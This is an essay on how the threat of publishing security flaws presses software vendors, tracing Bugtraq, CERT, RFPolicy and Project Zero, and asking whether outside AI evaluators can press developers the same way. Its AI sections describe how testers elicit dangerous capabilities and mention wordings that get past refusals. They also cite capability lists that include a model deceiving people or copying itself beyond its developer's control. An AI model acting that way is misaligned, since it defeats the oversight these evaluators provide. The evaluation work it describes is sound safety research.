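# The threat of full disclosure as leverage over software vendors and AI developers

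## Software flaws, dangerous capabilities and the people who find them

Full disclosure means publishing all the details of a security flaw, whether or not the product's maker has fixed it. Since the 1990s, people who find such flaws have used the prospect of publication to press software companies that ignored their reports. Outside bodies now also test artificial intelligence (AI) models for abilities that could help someone mount a serious cyberattack or make a biological weapon. It is much less clear that these testers can press a company in the same way, because publishing the details of a dangerous ability may help people who want to misuse it.

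### An unanswered report

A fairly ordinary case began on 25 March 2025, when the security firm ERNW wrote to Airoha, which makes the Bluetooth chips in many brands of wireless headphones. ERNW had found that headphones with these chips often accepted connections from any device in range without pairing, the step in which two Bluetooth devices agree on a shared key. A stranger within about ten metres could read and rewrite the headphones' memory, copy the key that the owner's phone used to recognise the headphones, and then connect to the phone by impersonating them.

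Airoha did not answer. ERNW wrote again on 31 March, tried a web form on 7 April, and on 14 April said it would take the matter to Germany's federal information security office and some of the headphone brands. Airoha first replied on 27 May, nine weeks after the report. *Bluetooth Headphone Jacking*, a post on ERNW's blog Insinuator, attributes some of the silence to technical trouble with email and praises Airoha's conduct from then on. The brands' responses varied. Beyerdynamic answered within four days, which ERNW credits to a coming European Union law on product security. Marshall sent automatic receipts. Sony pointed ERNW to a reporting programme whose terms would have barred it from telling Airoha or any other manufacturer about the flaws. By ERNW's account, Sony engaged only when it learned that the researchers would present the flaws at a conference. ERNW does not say when Sony learned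 of the talk, so its account is the only evidence that the two events were linked.

During such a silence, a finder, meaning the outside person or body that discovers a flaw, can drop the matter, keep waiting or publish. The first two leave the flaw in the product, where an attacker may find it, while publishing warns users and attackers together. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American body that has passed reports between finders and companies since 1988, regards all three options as open to the finder. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adds a fourth, which is to ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to keep trying. As a rule of thumb, the guide treats a company that used to reply as having stopped once the finder has tried repeatedly and heard nothing for at least two weeks, and either an agreed publication date has passed or, if none was set, six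 weeks have passed since the last reply. A finder who then decides to publish should send the company a copy a few days ahead.

Insinuator's *Security Advisory*, published on 26 June, 93 days after ERNW's first report, described the flaws and listed the headphones ERNW had confirmed as affected. It left out the attack code and even the name of the protocol that gave access to the memory. ERNW published the full details on 27 December.

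### The vocabulary of disclosure

The missing pairing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in a product that lets an attacker do what the product is meant to prevent. An exploit is a program or series of steps that uses a vulnerability. Finders often write one, called "proof-of-concept code", to show that the flaw is real.

The vendor is the company or project that makes the product and can issue a fix for it, usually a patch, which is an update that corrects the faulty code. In the headphone case, two layers of vendor had to act. Airoha supplied corrected software to the brands on 4 June, and each brand then had to build it into an update for each of its models. When ERNW first published three weeks later, it knew of no headphones with an update available to owners. Some owners may never get it. According to CERT/CC's *Skullcandy Dime 3 wireless earbuds contain an unauthenticated Bluetooth pairing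 vulnerability* (2026), a corrected version exists for that model, but existing owners have no known way to install it.

Until a patch arrives, users may still be able to protect themselves with a work-around that doesn't depend on the vendor. ERNW advised journalists, diplomats and others with reason to fear surveillance to stop using the headphones for the time being and to delete the pairing from their phones. One of the main benefits of early publication is that owners learn of the flaw and can take such steps, which need only a minute.

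Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* defines full disclosure, in the stricter sense that many contributors to early security mailing lists such as Bugtraq had in mind, as telling everyone as soon as possible. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and publishes once a fix exists or an agreed time, the protected period, has passed. ERNW, for example, gave Airoha 90 days. CERT/CC calls this period an "embargo", and its guidance to vendors describes it as a courtesy from the finder or coordinator, which the vendor cannot insist on unless the two have a binding agreement. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* acknowledges that a coordinated disclosure may therefore become a full one if finder and vendor fail to agree on a date, and both sides know this when they negotiate.

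Many vendors prefer the phrase "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* advises against it because people who use the phrase assume their own view of what is responsible. Vendors think it irresponsible to publish a flaw without a patch, while finders think the same of leaving a flaw unpatched.

The argument over full disclosure continues. In the spring of 2026 an anonymous researcher calling themselves Nightmare Eclipse published attack code for six flaws in Microsoft products without warning the company. The researcher seemed to be acting on a grievance, and promised more for 14 July. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft hits out over irresponsible vulnerability disclosure* quotes Microsoft's reply that putting such code in the hands of attackers is "never justifiable". In late June another researcher began posting exploits for open-source projects, eventually more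 than 30, again without telling the maintainers. This researcher wanted nothing from the maintainers, and told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits*, that working exploits were the best way to draw newcomers into the field. A security analyst told the magazine that attackers were already using the worst of the flaws, but someone else had reported that flaw through formal channels, so the attackers may not have needed the posted exploit.

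Publishing of that sort is full disclosure without leverage. Leverage is the ability to change what a company does by making some consequence depend on its conduct, and a finder who publishes at once and asks for nothing sets no such condition. A finder in ERNW's position needs leverage because it wants a repair that it cannot make itself. With closed-source software, usually only the vendor can make one. 0patch writes its own patches for Windows and so has a commercial interest in the exceptions, but its post *Dropping a 0day?* grants that a researcher who will not sell a flaw to attackers may then feel that publication is the only option left.

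### Who tests AI models, and how

AI models have vulnerabilities too, but their testers worry most about finding dangerous capabilities, which are things a model can do that would help cause severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine, among them finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems, deceiving people, helping to build weapons, and copying itself beyond its developer's control. The paper is concerned with harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A developer, the company that trains and offers a model, may not have intended it to have these capabilities. General-purpose models pick up their abilities in training, and new abilities often surprise the people who ran the training.

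Developers test for such capabilities themselves, and Shevlane and colleagues consider this indispensable because a company's own staff know the model best and have the fullest access to it. But those staff work for the company that wants to sell the model, so third-party evaluators, private or governmental, also test models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. METR, a non-profit research group then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, does similar work for the British government and can draw on the state's knowledge of security threats. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, concentrates on whether models could help someone do harm with biology.

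AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the change of name, describes in unusual detail how a test runs. Much of the work happens before testing begins. The evaluators set out a path to harm, specifying who might misuse the model, for what purpose, and at which step its help would matter. They often cannot test the last step directly, because testing whether a model helps someone carry out a mass-casualty attack would itself be dangerous. Instead, they choose a safer substitute task and ask experts in the field whether success at it is good evidence of the danger. AISI also writes its tasks, scoring rules and an outline of its report in advance, because a developer with a launch date may leave little time.

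Evaluators then need access to the model, which only the developer can give before the model goes on sale. AISI asks for more access than customers get: a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, the means to switch off other safeguards, and permission to train the model further. It asks for this because a model that refuses a request may well be able to answer it, and a determined user may find a way round the refusal.

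The evaluators then try to bring out the ability by rewording instructions, adjusting settings, training the model on similar problems, or adding software that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps. The combination that succeeds is called the elicitation method. To avoid fooling themselves, they tune the method on one set of tasks and test it on another.

AISI's plan is to start with cheap tests and move to costly ones if the results are troubling:

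- Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. The model answers questions in a field such as chemistry, and a second model marks the answers against a rubric written by experts. In a cyber test the model may have to break into a practice computer system and find a hidden "flag".
- If the scores suggest a marked advance on earlier models, staff spend another week or two devising better elicitation and reading individual successes and failures.
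- The most thorough stage can last several weeks. Specialists probe the model at length, and the evaluators may run an uplift study, in which they compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with ordinary tools such as internet search.

A raw score means little by itself, so AISI compares it with the scores of human experts, novices or other models, depending on whose misuse it is worried about. It then reports the results to the developer, before launch if possible. If the model fails a test, the evaluators may not have found the right method, and AISI admits that it is far from being able to claim it can get as much out of a model as a skilled and motivated user could. A success is stronger evidence, provided the stand-in task was well chosen. AISI thought the science was too young for an outside evaluation to certify a model as safe.

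By the end, the evaluators know the model's score and which tasks it can do, and they have the elicitation method and records of the model doing those tasks. To protect this material, AISI uses code names for the companies and for each round of testing, and gives access only to staff who need it. Confidentiality terms with the developer may also restrict how the material is used.

### When the product works as it should

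ERNW found that the headphones accepted connections from devices their owners had not paired. Airoha and the brands had no reason to want this, and a patched pair rejects those devices and plays music as before. The flaw was a vulnerability, meaning a failure of the product to do what its maker intended. A model that gives correct and usable advice on making a weapon has no such flaw. It is dangerous because it answers well, which is what a general-purpose model is for, and it may be drawing on the same knowledge that makes it useful to a chemist or a vaccine researcher.

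A model can have a flaw and a dangerous capability at the same time. If a developer has trained a model to refuse questions about weapons and a finder discovers a wording that gets past the refusal, the safeguard has failed. The finder therefore has a vulnerability to report in the ordinary sense, and the developer can try to repair it, but the repair doesn't remove the model's underlying knowledge of weapons. AISI tests the strength of safeguards separately from the capabilities they are supposed to restrict.

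This difference changes what a finder can ask for, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that a developer faced with a worrying result might study its cause, alter the training, build a smaller model, restrict who may use it, or hold it back. Most of these take time or make the model less useful. It can also be hard to tell who should act. The web edition of CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes a weakness common to all classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, a standard method of machine learning. CERT/CC staff could not tell whom to notify, because the method's inventors had not built the products and nobody had a list of the companies that had. By contrast, when one company's model has a dangerous capability, the developer is the obvious party to approach,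 at least while it controls access to the model.

Publishing findings poses a harder problem for evaluators than it did for ERNW. An information hazard is a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information. Exploit code for an unpatched flaw is one, so ERNW withheld the code for six months while the brands worked on their updates. A record of a model explaining how to make a weapon may remain hazardous for far longer, and readers could use the elicitation method to obtain more such explanations. Members of the public could also do little in response, whereas a headphone owner can delete a pairing. The difficulty is what a finder can do when the party able to act does not and publishing would itself do harm.

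## How publishing became a way to press vendors

In the early 1990s, people who found a security flaw in Unix, the operating system of many machines on the internet, often reported it to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT). CERT told the vendors in confidence and announced the flaw once a vendor had a patch. It could not make a vendor write one, and administrators complained that they heard nothing for months while intruders used the flaws against them. Some began to publish flaws themselves, partly to help one another and partly because vendors seemed to respond to publicity. Over the next two decades, people who found flaws came to threaten vendors with publication on a set date.

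### CERT and the founding of Bugtraq

One such complaint dates from February 1994, after CERT had warned that intruders were recording passwords as they crossed the network. Barry Shein, who ran an early internet provider, wrote that he had described the method to CERT the previous July. He said that little had happened since, apart from break-ins at "tens of thousands" of sites. In *Re: If Orson Welles were only alive...*, John Hawkinson (1994) quoted Shein and added that intruders had broken into his own site the same way in October. He and his colleagues had announced the break-in publicly, against CERT's advice, and many administrators had replied that it had happened to them too.

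CERT had defenders. In the same discussion, Stan Barber (1994) of the Texas Medical Center said that CERT had been very helpful in tracing the intruders' activity at other sites and alerting the people affected. That help came after a break-in, though, and Shein had wanted a warning before one. In a message quoted by Michael Neuman (1994) in *Re: UnixWare*, Gene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, said the critics were blaming the wrong party, since CERT fixed nothing itself and the vendors were the slow ones. He may well have been right about the delays, but by staying silent until a vendor was ready, CERT gave the vendor little reason to hurry. Bennett Todd (1994), in *Re: Pro Disclosure*, wrote that his site no longer bothered reporting bugs to CERT, which could learn about them from Bugtraq like everyone else.

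Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list on 5 November 1993. Some earlier security lists admitted only approved experts, but anyone could join Bugtraq and read its archive. In *FROM THE MODERATOR*, Chasin (1994) reminded subscribers that the list was for detailed discussion of Unix holes: "what they are, how to exploit, and what to do to fix them". The list had about 2,000 members by then and over 40,000 by February 2000. Elias Levy, who wrote as Aleph One, moderated it from June 1996 until October 2001.

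### Two reasons to publish

Supporters of full disclosure gave two reasons for it, often without distinguishing them. The first was self-defence, because users who know about a flaw can protect themselves whatever the vendor does. The second was pressure on vendors, who would fix a flaw sooner if their customers knew about it. The security writer Bruce Schneier relied on both. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), he argued that secrecy makes sense only if attackers cannot find flaws for themselves and companies will spend money fixing flaws that nobody has heard of, and he rejected both assumptions.

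But the two reasons can call for different behaviour. To help users defend themselves, a finder has to publish enough detail for them to act on. A finder who wants a patch may do better never to publish an unpatched flaw, provided the vendor believes the finder would.

Jeremy Rauch's *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (1999) gives the clearest statement of the self-defence argument. Rauch was a founder of SecurityFocus, which by then owned Bugtraq. He wrote that the "sole purpose" of full disclosure was to give people the knowledge to judge their risks and act, not to embarrass vendors. They could test their own networks for a flaw, install a patch, or use a work-around that another subscriber had written. He argued that confidential reporting rested on the false assumption that the honest finder was the first to discover the flaw, when attackers had sometimes had an exploit for months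 or years. He also said that Bugtraq always encouraged people to notify the vendor before posting.

Rauch also claimed that open discussion had made software better. As an example, he wrote that new exploits of buffer overruns had slowed from ten a week to a trickle. A buffer overrun occurs when a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, which lets an attacker overwrite the memory next to it. Rauch was too hopeful. A year later, another supporter of full disclosure put buffer overruns first in a list of mistakes that vendors kept repeating, and in 2001 the Code Red worm spread through one in Microsoft's web server.

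Levy also begins his account of the early list with self-defence. He recalled that vendors were not making patches, so subscribers concentrated on how to fix the software themselves. But the posting rules he kept as moderator also allowed subscribers to put pressure on vendors. *Usage guidelines for BUGTRAQ* (Aleph One, 1996) invited exploits, patches and work-arounds, as well as subscribers' experiences of dealing with vendors, so Bugtraq could serve as a public record of which companies ignored reports. In *full disclosure and vendor education*, Antonomasia (1999) suggested a more modest use for that record. He described the kind of supplier that answers a report of a serious hole by saying it knows of no security issues with its "industry-leading product". Even if customers could not make such a supplier think, he wrote, an archive gave them something to show it.

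The argument that disclosure puts pressure on vendors had appeared on the list by its second year. David Miller (1994), in *Re: Security through obscurity, etc.*, compared CERT with 8lgm, a group that published notices of Unix flaws. He preferred 8lgm because it posed a "credible threat" of disclosure in the near term, enough to force vendors to react. An earlier message in the same discussion shows how different pressing vendors was from self-defence. Its writer would have been happy to see 8lgm go away, because its notice of a flaw in the login program of SCO's Unix had offered neither a fix nor a work-around. Such a notice may still worry SCO, but it does little to help administrators protect their systems.

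Chris Wysopal, writing as Weld Pond, belonged to the L0pht, a well-known Boston hacker group that published flaws in commercial software. In *Do security holes demand full disclosure?* (2000), he had no doubt that some flaws would have gone unfixed for many months if the finder had not been going to publish the details. He had spoken to researchers who never intended to publish, and vendors treated them very differently from how they treated the L0pht. Microsoft and Lotus had recently taken only two weeks to produce fixes for flaws he reported. He thought large vendors had adjusted to people talking about flaws in their products, so it now made sense to report flaws to them before publishing.

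His comparison is suggestive because the vendors were dealing with the same kind of report, and the main difference he mentions is whether the finder would publish. But it is one man's impression, and vendors may have answered the L0pht quickly because it was famous or because its reports were good. Weld Pond also saw that publication could not make programmers learn from old mistakes and did not get most users to install the patches.

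### The case against publishing

Weld Pond was replying to Marcus Ranum, the head of a security company, who had attacked full disclosure in a keynote speech at the Black Hat security conference that summer. Ranum complained that published exploits armed unskilled attackers, known as script kiddies. In *seeking comments on disclosure articles*, smcalearney (2007) summarised his later, stronger position that disclosure was a marketing ploy that had never been meant to improve security and had only fed a grey market in exploits. Some hackers, under the name "antisec", also wanted publication to stop, because they thought it enriched the security industry.

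Weld Pond agreed that keeping flaws secret would mean fewer script kiddies. But he expected worse attackers to replace them, people who could find flaws themselves or buy them, and who would know that each one would stay useful for months. Neither he nor Ranum could measure how many such people there were, and the argument depends largely on that number.

The best-known attack on full disclosure came from Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre. In 2001, Code Red, Nimda and other worms (programs that spread by themselves between computers) had done damage that he put in the billions of dollars. Culp (2001), in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, blamed the people who publish step-by-step instructions for exploiting a flaw. Every worm he named used a flaw for which such instructions were widely available. The worms also used the published techniques, and sometimes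 the same file names and identical code.

Culp then responded to his opponents' arguments. He wrote that administrators do not need to know how a flaw works to install a patch, any more than a person needs to know how to cause a headache before taking an aspirin. He also argued that publication had not prompted users to act, because few had installed the patches even though vendors had released them long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before. As for pressure on vendors, he warned that if openness about flaws always led to attacks, vendors would have to protect their customers in some other way, implying that they might stop being open.

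Culp's evidence about patches damages the argument that disclosure lets users defend themselves, or at least the hope that most users will act on what they read. It does much less damage to the argument that disclosure puts pressure on vendors. The vendors had produced the patches, which is all that such pressure is supposed to achieve, and Culp did not claim that they would have done so as quickly if nobody had planned to publish. In his warning, he even concedes that publication affects what vendors do.

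According to The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001), large companies and security vendors welcomed the essay and nearly everyone else panned it. eWeek's *Killing the Messenger* accused Microsoft of blaming others for its own mistakes. The following summer, two security consultants, Morgenstern and Parker, gave a more useful answer in *The Realities of Disclosure* (2002). They objected to the aspirin comparison because researchers keep finding new flaws, and an administrator who does not understand an old flaw may close it in a way that opens the system to another attack. They wanted people who found flaws to tell the vendor first and, if the vendor ignored them, to publish an advisory, for example on Bugtraq.

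At Black Hat at the end of July 2002, Richard Clarke, the White House adviser on cybersecurity, encouraged researchers to keep looking for flaws. He asked them to tell the vendor first, then the government if the vendor did not respond, and to wait for a patch before publishing. The old complaint about CERT applies to this plan too. A public body that receives a report in confidence can help only if it has some leverage over the vendor, and researchers who followed Clarke's plan would have given up their own leverage, the threat of publishing before there was a patch.

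Others thought Bugtraq itself had become too cautious. In July 2002, as the security company Symantec prepared to buy SecurityFocus, *New security mailing list.. full-disclosure* (2002) announced an unmoderated rival for those who felt Bugtraq had changed for the worse.

### From publication to a deadline

Some finders had already moved away from the practice Culp attacked by the time he wrote. In June 2000 a researcher who called himself Rain Forest Puppy told Bugtraq that he was tired of hearing vendors say they "were never given a chance". He said he would therefore follow a written policy from then on, and that others were free to copy it (rain forest puppy, 2000, *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*).

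The second version, rain forest puppy's *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (2000), followed in October, after more than 400 suggestions from readers. The finder emails the vendor, which has five working days to reply. If the vendor doesn't reply, the finder should publish. If it does, the finder may wait, and should wait if the vendor gives good reasons and seems to be working on a fix. The vendor must then report progress at least every five working days, and if it stops reporting, the finder may publish. Rain forest puppy told vendors who wanted longer that strictly speaking they were entitled to nothing, but that good behaviour would probably earn them more time. He discouraged finders from asking for money, since it could look like extortion, but expected vendors to credit them.

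Rain Forest Puppy supplied a paragraph for finders to paste at the top of their first email, telling the vendor about the policy and the five days. This let the vendor prevent publication, or at least postpone it, by its own conduct.

A deadline is a threat, unlike instant publication, because the vendor can still avoid the publicity by doing what the finder wants. A vendor that first learns of a flaw from Bugtraq has every reason to hurry, since attackers and customers have just learned of it too, but it is too late to avoid the publicity. If the threat works, users also get the patch before attackers get the details.

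Such threats became believable only because instant publication was an established practice. Schneier, in *Debating Full Disclosure*, thought the threat of publishing almost as good as publishing, but possible only because full disclosure was the norm. He had once written that full disclosure was the only thing that forces vendors to fix security problems. *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006), a reply on the blog Shostack + Friends, argued that vendors were instead moved by the threat of disclosure and by what disclosure would do to their customers. Rich Mogull, an industry analyst, disliked full disclosure because it helps attackers, but in a 2006 essay reprinted as *Research Revisited* (2014), he wrote that without the threat many vendors would hide flaws and avoid the cost of patching them. Securosis' *How Full Disclosure is Like Torture* adds that the threat is worth more than publication, because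 a finder who has published cannot take it back.

A finder who lets the deadline pass loses some of this leverage. According to a former employee, the security firm RepSec asked Sun Microsystems in 1998 to fix several flaws in Solaris within two weeks. Sun wanted at least a month, and RepSec waited more than two months. Then one of RepSec's customers lost patience and posted the details to Bugtraq, and Sun released a patch within days. Sun may have nearly finished the patch by then, so the post may not have prompted it. But the employee thought Sun handled RepSec's later reports just as slowly because RepSec had not kept to its deadline.

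CERT, whose silence had driven administrators to Bugtraq, accepted in October 2000 that vendors needed a deadline and adopted its own. It would now publish a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch, though it might change the date if attackers were already using the flaw or the repair required a change to an established standard. It would not publish exploits.

A year later, in November 2001, Microsoft and five security companies agreed to leave exploit code and technical detail out of their first public advisory on any flaw and wait 30 days before publishing more, Poulsen (2001) reported in *Microsoft Reveals Anti-Disclosure Plan*. The 30 days started with the advisory rather than the report to the vendor, so they gave users time to install a patch but didn't limit how long the vendor took to write one. The group also planned to propose an internet standard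 that would include timetables for vendors. Its chief architect, Wysopal, formerly known as Weld Pond, said he wanted the standard to be as strict on vendors as on researchers. Morgenstern and Parker reported that the draft he co-wrote in February 2002 got only a tepid reception.

Levy called the group an "information cartel". Its members could share the details during the 30 days with one another and with clients who signed a confidentiality agreement, so they would know more than their competitors and the public. Marc Maiffret, whose company eEye had found several serious flaws in Microsoft's web server, thought the rules would spare Microsoft embarrassment. He said eEye already waited for vendors to produce a patch, but he rejected leaving out the technical details afterwards.

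By the end of the decade, even people who condemned instant publication took a deadline for granted. In January 2010 Evgeny Legerov, the founder of a Russian security firm, announced that he would publish a series of flaws in databases and web servers without telling most of the vendors. He told the journalist Krebs (2010) that working with vendors was a waste of time, and mentioned a two-year-old RealPlayer flaw that he had reported. His firm also sold exploits, so he had a commercial reason to dislike waiting. Dmitri Alperovitch of the security company McAfee called the plan irresponsible, but advised researchers to give the vendor 60 to 90 days, allow a reasonable extension, and "release and move on" if it did not respond.

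### Cisco and EZPhotoSales

Vendors could also make threats. In July 2005 Michael Lynn, a researcher at Internet Security Systems, was due to speak at Black Hat about Cisco's routers, which carried much of the internet's traffic. He had found a way for an attacker to run their own code on the routers, which many people had thought impracticable. His employer, a founding member of the Microsoft group, supported the talk at first, but shortly before the conference it and Cisco decided to withdraw the talk. Cisco had the pages cut out of the printed proceedings. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway. Cisco and Internet Security Systems sued him and the conference the same day. He settled within about a day, agreeing not to discuss the material again and to hand over what he had.

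Cisco had already patched the flaw that Lynn used in his demonstration, so he was not pressing for a repair. He wanted Cisco's customers to understand how serious such flaws were and to update their routers, which is the self-defence argument again. The lawsuit came too late to stop the talk and probably brought it a larger audience, but it showed other researchers that they could be sued for publishing. A finder deciding whether to carry out a threat has to consider that risk, and a vendor that knows this may take the threat less seriously. In 2014, Mogull thought that the legal climate had led some researchers to keep their findings to themselves.

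The maker of EZPhotoSales, a program for selling photographs online, gave way instead. In March 2007 Seth Fogie found and reported numerous flaws in the program, but nothing happened for five months. In August a post on Bugtraq pointed readers to an article describing the flaws, and a patch appeared several days later, though the vendor had said it wasn't sure it could fix everything without rewriting the program. twistedmoney99 (2007), who summarised the affair for the technology site Slashdot in *Full-Disclosure Wins Again*, concluded that the company had just needed some motivation.

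That is the most likely reading, but readers of the summary raised two good objections. One doubted that a company could test the flaws, design a repair and release it in under a week, and guessed that it had already been working on the patch. Another worried that a vendor in such a hurry would block the published exploit but leave the underlying weakness in place. This is a real possibility, since the vendor had just said that a full repair might need a rewrite. The summary also doesn't mention Fogie setting a date. The case is therefore evidence that publishing can get a vendor to act after a private report has failed, but it doesn't show whether a threat would have been enough.

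### Ninety days

For more than a decade, Google's security researchers let vendors set the timetable for fixing the flaws they reported. According to Google Project Zero (2019), the team Google formed in 2014 to look for flaws in widely used software, many fixes took over six months and some never came. Project Zero therefore gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before the team would publish it. Since 2015 it has allowed another 14 days if the vendor commits to releasing a patch within that time. The limit is seven days for flaws that attackers are already using.

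Project Zero states its terms in the report to the vendor, as Rain Forest Puppy advised, but it leaves much less to discretion. Courtesy and regular updates do not earn a vendor more time. By July 2025 Google had granted extensions beyond the standard terms in only 10 of 2,103 cases, among them Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of processors, which got 216 days. If a vendor says that it will not fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes immediately. It also publishes the details when a vendor meets the deadline, but under a rule from 2021 it does so 30 days after the patch, which benefits the vendor by letting its users protect themselves first.

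Project Zero argues that publishing a few unpatched flaws hardly helps attackers. An attack on a modern system usually needs several flaws, the team normally publishes only one, and an attacker skilled enough to build the rest could have found a substitute. If this is right, vendors must be responding less to the danger of attack than to how a missed deadline looks to their customers. Vendors have fixed the great majority of the flaws by the deadline, although that alone does not show how long they would have taken without one.

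In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it publishes some details of each report whatever the vendor does. Tim Willis (2025) announced that within about a week of reporting a bug, the team would name the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the day the deadline expires, but would hold back technical details until later. The main purpose was to alert companies that build on another company's product, as the headphone brands built on Airoha's chips, so that they could ask for the fix and pass it on. Willis accepted that some vendors would find the attention unwelcome. Making the deadline public also makes it harder for the vendor to miss it quietly and for Project Zero to let it slide.

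The trial was still running in the autumn of 2026. On 3 November Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 57 of that year's reports as closed, only three of them after more than 90 days. For 46 of the 57, the page listed the date a fix first reached a user's device as unknown, so it is hard to say whether the trial has shortened the wait for users. Another six flaws, one in a Samsung product and five in Android and Google's own Pixel phones, had passed their deadline without a fix. Two of those five had been awaiting a fix since 17 March.

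## What makes a threat to publish work

Vendors react very differently to the prospect of publication. Microsoft and Lotus hurried to respond to the L0pht, while Sun let RepSec's deadline pass. Part of the difference is that some flaws are harder to repair. Much of the rest depends on how much publication would harm the vendor, whether a patch would prevent that harm, and whether the vendor expects the finder to publish.

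### Threats and assurances

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book on military strategy, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished taking something by force from making someone hand it over. Force can accomplish only what needs no cooperation. Someone making an arrest can knock a man out, but a painful hold that eases when he moves toward the jail will make him walk there. Similarly, publishing a flaw does not patch it, so the finder has to make the vendor want to write a patch.

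On Schelling's account, a threat works only if the other side expects to be harmed if it does nothing and spared if it complies. A finder can bargain with a vendor this way only if complying would hurt the vendor less than publication would, and if the finder would rather have compliance than publish. Most finders would much rather have a patch than an embarrassed vendor, but a finder with a grievance, as Nightmare Eclipse seemed to have against Microsoft, may not.

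Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* explains why a finder needs a deadline. Schelling calls a threat meant to stop someone from acting "deterrence", and it can stand indefinitely without a deadline. A threat meant to make someone act, which he calls "compellence", needs one, because otherwise the other side can keep putting off compliance. The deadline must allow enough time to comply, but not so much that compliance becomes unnecessary. Schelling adds that "do something" is a vaguer demand than "do nothing". A vendor told to fix a flaw may block the finder's exploit without fixing the underlying weakness, as one reader feared the maker of EZPhotoSales would.

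A threat also needs an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" gives a man a reason to stop only if he believes that stopping will keep him safe. With deterrence, each day without a shot confirms the assurance. Compellence requires the victim to give way before finding out whether the other side will demand more, so people who pay blackmailers have little to rely on. Schelling thought a long record of keeping one's word might help.

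A threat is credible if the target expects the threatener to carry it out unless the target complies. *credible commitments*, a text on threats and promises from the University of California, San Diego, argues that the harm need not fall more heavily on the target than on the threatener, though people often assume it must. Finders have used all three of its methods for making a threat or promise believable: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk.

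### Five conditions

Applied to software flaws, this gives five conditions for a threat to publish to work:

1. The finder is free to publish.
2. Publication would cost the vendor something it cares about.
3. The vendor has a remedy.
4. The finder would really publish if the vendor ignored it.
5. Compliance stops publication or makes it harmless.

Contracts and courts can take away a researcher's freedom to publish. Sony's reporting programme would have barred ERNW from telling even the maker of the faulty chips, and Michael Lynn settled with Cisco by agreeing not to discuss his findings again. Researchers can also sell this freedom. TippingPoint, a security company that paid researchers for flaws, had them sign a contract promising to reveal nothing until the vendor released a patch, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers, vendors try to strike 'artful balance'*. Researchers who signed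 could no longer press the vendor for a patch by threatening to publish.

To know how much publication would hurt a vendor, a finder has to know what the vendor values. The vendor may fear losing sales, or the expense of answering thousands of worried customers. A vendor whose customers cannot easily leave, or never hear about the flaw, has less to fear. The threat also depends on harm that has not yet happened. Schelling recalls vaguely threatening his children with his anger until one of them pointed out that he was already angry. Once attackers are openly using a flaw and newspapers have reported it, the vendor has already suffered much of the harm a finder could threaten.

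A threat to publish works only if the vendor has a remedy, which is easy to overlook because most software vendors have one. Schelling observes that a driver can make another driver give way by risking a collision, but cannot do this to an unmanned vehicle. A product whose maker has gone out of business is similar, since nobody is left to respond. The Skullcandy earbuds are close to this case because a threat could at most get the company to find a way for owners to install the fix.

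It is harder to know whether a finder would really publish. The vendor knows that a finder who wants to protect users would expose them by publishing. Schelling describes a scene in the film *A High Wind in Jamaica* in which a pirate captain holds a knife to the throat of a captive who knows where the money is. The captive keeps quiet because both men know that he can't tell the captain anything if he is dead. Schelling says that a man who threatens to throw a large bomb unless somebody moves has the same problem, because nobody will believe him until he has thrown it and done the damage.

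A finder is usually better placed than the pirate, because publishing can still bring a patch, as it probably did with EZPhotoSales. But a vendor may well doubt a finder who has only one flaw to report and clearly dislikes helping attackers. Finders who report many flaws can reduce this doubt by enforcing each deadline so that vendors believe the next. Publishing an unpatched flaw may do some harm, but it keeps later threats credible, which gives the finder a reason to carry out the current one. RepSec seems to have lost some credibility when it let Sun's deadline slide. CERT and Project Zero limited their own discretion by announcing a fixed number of days for every vendor. A threat can also be strengthened by risk outside the finder's control. RepSec's customers knew about the Solaris flaws too, so the flaws might have become public however long RepSec waited.

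Vendors tend to wear down a commitment to publish by asking for one more week, and then another, each time with a decent excuse. Schelling calls this approach "salami tactics." In his example, a child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, then wades, and no single step seems to deserve punishment. Rain Forest Puppy's policy left room for such delays, while Project Zero's leaves very little, which may seem harsh on a vendor that is honestly trying to fix the flaw.

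For a threat to publish to work, compliance must stop publication or make it harmless. Finders such as Project Zero publish even after the vendor has complied, but a patch can make publication harmless. The threat "one more step and I shoot" normally requires holding fire if the target stops, but Schelling allows an exception when the target can comply by moving out of range of someone who will certainly fire. A patch similarly protects users from the effects of publication. It also removes the blackmailer's problem, since a finder cannot use the same flaw to demand something else once users have installed the fix. Users who have not installed it remain exposed, as the worms of 2001 showed, and there may be no such patch at all for a dangerous capability in an AI model.

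### The vendor's choice of date

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models part of this mathematically. It assumes that most of the five conditions hold: a coordinator such as CERT is free to publish and certain to do so on the announced date, the vendor can write a patch, and the patch ends the danger. That leaves the cost to the vendor, which the coordinator can change by choosing when to publish.

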